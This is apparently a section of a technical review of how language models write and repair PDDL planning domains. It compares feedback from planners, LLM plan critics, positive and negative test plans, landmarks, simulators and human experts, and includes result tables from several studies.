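A planner that finds no plan can still provide some clues about why. *PDDLCoder* describes an agent, a language model that chooses which tool to use next, with tools for editing files, checking syntax and running Fast Downward. If a problem has no solution, the agent receives figures on the reachable facts and actions, the actions that Fast Downward discarded as impossible, and whether the goal can be satisfied. If the planner runs out of time or memory, the agent receives only that information.

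Such feedback can help a model find a restrictive fault. Kagitha and colleagues show a repair that adds a missing effect to the model's `stack` action, the one that makes the stacked block clear. They present the repair as a result of planner and validator feedback. But if the missing effect was the only fault in the files, any plan the planner found would have been correct, and the validator would have accepted it. Only the lack of a plan could then have prompted the repair.

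A model can also fix the planner's failure to find a plan by making the domain too permissive. In the earlier problem, c starts on a, and the `unstack` action fails to add `(clear ?y)`. The planner finds no plan because a never becomes clear. Adding the missing effect makes the problem solvable, but so does deleting the correct precondition `(clear ?x)` from `pick-up`. With that precondition deleted, the shortest plan has four actions and pulls a out from under c.

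Deleting a precondition never invalidates a plan, and adding one never makes a new plan valid. A loop that stops as soon as the planner finds a plan will therefore accept harmful deletions and never prompt the model to add a missing precondition. This suggests that models in such a loop tend to delete preconditions, but neither *PDDLCoder* nor Kagitha and colleagues report how many their models deleted during revision.

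The closest evidence comes from running the agent with fewer tools. The table shows the results for DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 problems from four domains. *PDDLCoder* checks each plan in an environment that the agent cannot access.

| Tools | Syntax error | No plan | Wrong plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Editing, syntax checks and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
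| The same, plus a plan critic | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

With the syntax checks and the planner, the agent produced plans for 101 problems instead of 87. The number of correct plans rose by 5 and the number of wrong plans by 9. The agent may have sometimes loosened an action until a plan appeared. The repaired files may also have already contained permissive faults that other errors had hidden. Each configuration ran only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

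The wrong plans also removed the advantage of using a planner. Without the critic, the agent solved 73 problems, while the same model solved 79 by reasoning step by step and writing the plans itself.

### A critic that reads the plan

The plan critic in *PDDLCoder* is another call to the language model. It receives the English descriptions, the action names and the plan, but not the PDDL files, and judges whether the plan is physically and logically possible. It substitutes for a human reader who would notice an impossible step. The critic reduced the number of wrong plans from 28 to 9.

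Most of the improvement came from Ring and Peg, a domain that the researchers wrote, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. Models often omitted the precondition that nothing lies on top of a ring when the arm picks it up, so the arm could take a ring from underneath another one. The critic exposed such permissive faults without a reference domain, and the number of Ring and Peg problems that the agent solved rose from 12 to 28 out of 30.

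The critic's feedback did not always lead to a good repair. In a run that *PDDLCoder* prints in full, the first plan puts a yellow ring on top of a green one and then removes the green ring. The critic objects that the arm would pick up the yellow ring. The agent responds by adding a predicate `peg_empty` and requiring a peg to be empty before the arm can place a ring on it, rather than recording which ring is on top.

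The new domain forbids all stacking. With four rings and five pegs, the planner still finds a plan, which the critic approves and the test environment accepts. But if each of the five pegs held a ring, the arm could only put a ring back where it came from. The agent has replaced a permissive fault with a restrictive one that this problem does not reveal.

In Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs, the critic did not help. The agent solved 15 of 20 problems with it and 17 without, a difference too small to mean much in single runs. The description requires the destination of every move to be a peg. Models often began with an action that broke this rule and did not correct it within the limit of 50 steps. The rule makes the action harder to write because the action still has to establish which disc is on top of the destination peg.

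How well the critic finds faults depends on the model running it. When Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, did all the work, 31 of its 96 plans were wrong, and *PDDLCoder* reports that its critic often overlooked problems. The order of work also matters. With the same tools in a fixed sequence, DeepSeek v4 Flash produced 25 wrong plans and only 60 correct ones.

The critic raised the average output per problem from about 15,100 to 32,800 tokens. It also checks only the plan it is given, so it cannot detect a missing precondition that doesn't affect that plan.

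### Plans that should work and plans that should fail

Someone who knows a domain can write test plans that the PDDL domain should accept or reject. A positive test plan should run to the end and reach the goal. A negative test plan should fail, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also specify the step at which this should happen. All earlier steps must work, so a domain that forbids every action doesn't pass.

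A restrictive fault can make a positive plan fail, but a permissive one usually cannot. A negative plan exposes a permissive fault if the forbidden step is possible.

The problem with c on a needs just two test plans to show why both kinds are useful:

- **Positive plan:** `(unstack c a)`, `(put-down c)`, `(pick-up b)`, `(stack b c)`, `(pick-up a)`, `(stack a b)`.
- **Negative plan:** `(pick-up b)`, `(stack b c)`, `(pick-up a)`, which should fail at the third step because c is still on a.

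Suppose `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)`. The positive plan passes, but the third step of the negative plan wrongly succeeds. Adding `(clear ?x)` to `pick-up` fixes this. Removing the effect `(handempty)` from `stack` would also make the third step fail, because the hand would still count as occupied after releasing b. The positive plan rules out this bad repair because it uses the hand again after stacking b.

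Suppose instead that `unstack` does not add `(clear ?y)`. The positive plan then stops at `(pick-up a)`. Either adding the missing effect or deleting the precondition `(clear ?x)` from `pick-up` would let it continue. A planner or a positive plan alone would not rule out the deletion, but the negative plan does.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used both kinds of plan in their experiments with planted faults, which compared language models with a symbolic method by Lin and colleagues. The symbolic method collects possible repairs for each failed test and searches for the smallest set that makes every test pass. This guarantees that the repaired actions pass the tests, but the repairs often differ from the ones that would undo the planted faults, and the method's average F1 is only 0.49. Several small repairs may pass the same tests, and the method does not use the names of actions and predicates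 to choose between them.

GLM 5.2, the language model with the highest F1 (0.87), did worse than the symbolic method on the tests. Its repaired domains passed only 82 per cent on average, and 6 per cent in the Thoughtful domain. It received only the faulty domains, not the test plans. The table also includes the condition in which models received both the domains and the plans.

| Model and reasoning setting | F1, plans hidden | Tests passed, plans hidden | F1, plans shown | Tests passed, plans shown |
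|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, default | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GLM 5.2, highest | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, default | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, highest | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The plans helped DeepSeek V4 Pro pass more tests, especially with more reasoning, but made little difference to GLM 5.2. The best result was 92 per cent, but even then only 6 per cent of the tests passed in one domain, again Thoughtful. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once is difficult and can exceed a model's context window.

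Tests can fail despite a high F1 because one remaining fault in a frequently used action can spoil most plans. The researchers do not report positive and negative tests separately, so it is unknown whether the remaining faults were mainly permissive or restrictive. They propose letting a language model rank plausible repairs while a symbolic program ensures that all tests pass, but have not yet built this system.

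### Valid plans and necessary actions

Feedback from positive plans alone also improves domains that models write from scratch. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) tested this using five problems per domain, with up to two valid plans each. VAL replayed these plans in the model's domain. If a plan failed, the model was told which action was not applicable or that the plan had missed the goal.

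They used no negative plans, but their other kind of feedback can serve a similar purpose. It uses landmarks, which here are sets of actions such that every valid plan must include at least one action from each set. In the problem with c on a, every correct plan contains `(unstack c a)`, because the hand cannot reach a otherwise. The four-action plan that pulls a out from under c lacks this action, so a landmark check can expose the missing precondition. But the check ignores order, so the faulty plan in which the hand holds two blocks would pass, because it has the same six actions as the correct plan.

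The table shows scores averaged over eight domains, with 20 trials each. The score is the mean of two percentages: the share of reference plans that are valid in the written domain, and the share of the written domain's plans that are valid in the reference domain. In the three conditions with feedback, the model received one randomly chosen message at a time.

| Model | No feedback | Valid plans | Landmarks | Both |
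|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 44 | 47 | 48 | 45 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 64 | 71 | 67 |

Landmarks did at least as well as valid plans, although they contain less detail. Combining the two did not give the best results, even though valid plans expose restrictive faults and landmarks can expose permissive ones. Oswald and colleagues report only a single score covering both kinds of fault, so their results do not show which faults each kind of feedback removed.

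They also tried a search that rates several revised domains by how many of the valid plans fail in each, with fewer failures being better. It continues with the best-rated domain and stops when no plan fails. A domain with correct effects but no preconditions would therefore get the best possible rating.

This preference may have affected the results in Checkers. When GPT-5 nano received both kinds of feedback and the search chose between revisions, its domains scored exactly 50 per cent on average, with a standard error that rounded to zero. The simplest explanation is that nearly every domain scored 100 per cent in one direction and 0 in the other. These domains were probably too permissive, because the search favours domains that accept the valid plans, but only the two separate percentages could confirm this.

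Test plans are easy to replay, but somebody has to produce them. Oswald and colleagues generated both the plans and the landmarks from reference domains. A person without a reference domain would have to write the plans by hand and, for negative plans, think of the forbidden shortcut in advance.

### Simulators

A simulator can provide feedback on each action, not just on whole plans. Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025), in *LODGE*, describe a system in which a model writes a domain and a plan for a task and then tries the actions in simulation. For every action, the system makes three checks:

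1. It checks whether the written preconditions hold in the simulated state.
2. It runs the corresponding skill, such as closing the gripper, and records any error message.
3. It compares the observed changes with the written effects.

If there is a mismatch, a language model attributes it to the action, the plan or the choice of skill and suggests a correction. The system allows up to 20 rounds of replanning per task.

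Comparing an action's written effects with the simulator's results can reveal a forgotten delete effect even if the plan works. If `pick-up` does not delete `(handempty)`, that fact stays true under the written action after the hand picks up a block, but it is false in the simulator. A planner or a positive test plan would not expose this fault.

Missing preconditions are harder to find, because the preconditions the model wrote may all hold, and only an error message from the skill can show that another is missing. In the household and logistics simulations, most skills return an error when the robot uses them in the wrong state. But in a furniture assembly task that Kienle and colleagues also tried, the skills are general movements that rarely produce such errors.

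The researchers compared their domains with those produced by Guan and colleagues' procedure, run without its human corrections. The table shows the average number of errors in the actions relevant to a task, first for that procedure and then for the system with the simulator.

| Domain and model | Preconditions | Effects | Missing definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, GPT-4o mini | 5.7 / 0.2 | 1.4 / 0 | 3.7 / 2.1 |
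| Logistics, GPT-4.1 mini | 2.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0.3 |
| Household, GPT-4o mini | 12.6 / 1.7 | 8.5 / 0 | 6.7 / 6.1 |
| Household, GPT-4.1 mini | 7.3 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 3.8 / 2.5 |

Errors in preconditions and effects almost disappeared, but many definitions were still missing. The simulator may not account for all of this improvement, because the system also divides tasks into smaller ones and writes only the actions that a task seems to need. The table counts missing and extra preconditions together, so it does not show how many permissive faults remained.

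With GPT-4.1 mini, the system solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. The domains from the other procedure solved none, often because they had two predicates for one property, such as `appliance-on` and `appliance-off`, and actions updated only one. However, GPT-4.1 mini solved 17 logistics tasks and the same 13 household tasks without a domain, by writing plans and correcting them with the simulator.

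Kienle and colleagues let the language model propose the plans because a planner can exploit flaws in the domain. They also tested showing the model a planner's plan as a suggestion. Without a general description of the logistics domain, the suggestion reduced GPT-4.1 mini's successes from 20 to 15. With the description, GPT-4.1 mini's successes rose from 11 to 12 and GPT-4o mini's rose from 1 to 7. They conclude that weaker models benefit more from the planner's help than they suffer when it exploits flaws. The mixed results for GPT-4.1 mini do not establish that permissive faults caused its losses.

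This method needs a simulator and, for every predicate, a program that determines whether the predicate is true in the simulated state. Predicates that the model invents have no such program, so the system cannot check them. The paper's later version, *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), still lists the need for predefined predicates as a limitation. The method also requires many model calls, since GPT-4.1 mini needed an average of 14 rounds of replanning on household tasks.

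### People

Guan and colleagues' experts corrected GPT-4's actions by describing each error to the model. They needed 59 messages to fix 56 factual errors, little more than one message per error. (The number of messages happens to equal GPT-4's total number of errors, which included three syntax errors.)

These corrections covered faults in both directions, including missing preconditions that no parser or planner would have reported. GPT-4 could usually write the missing literal once someone pointed it out. The main difficulty with these faults was finding them, which a person could do without waiting for a plan that relied on the error.

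This feedback took expert time because the three domains contained 41 actions with more than 400 parameters and literals, and the graduate students who checked them had to know both PDDL and the intended behaviour. Someone who reads only English translations of the actions needs less training but may miss a condition that appears in a comment and not in the code.

The count of 56 errors also includes only those the experts noticed. If GPT-4 left out a precondition that the experts didn't think of either, the omission would not be counted.
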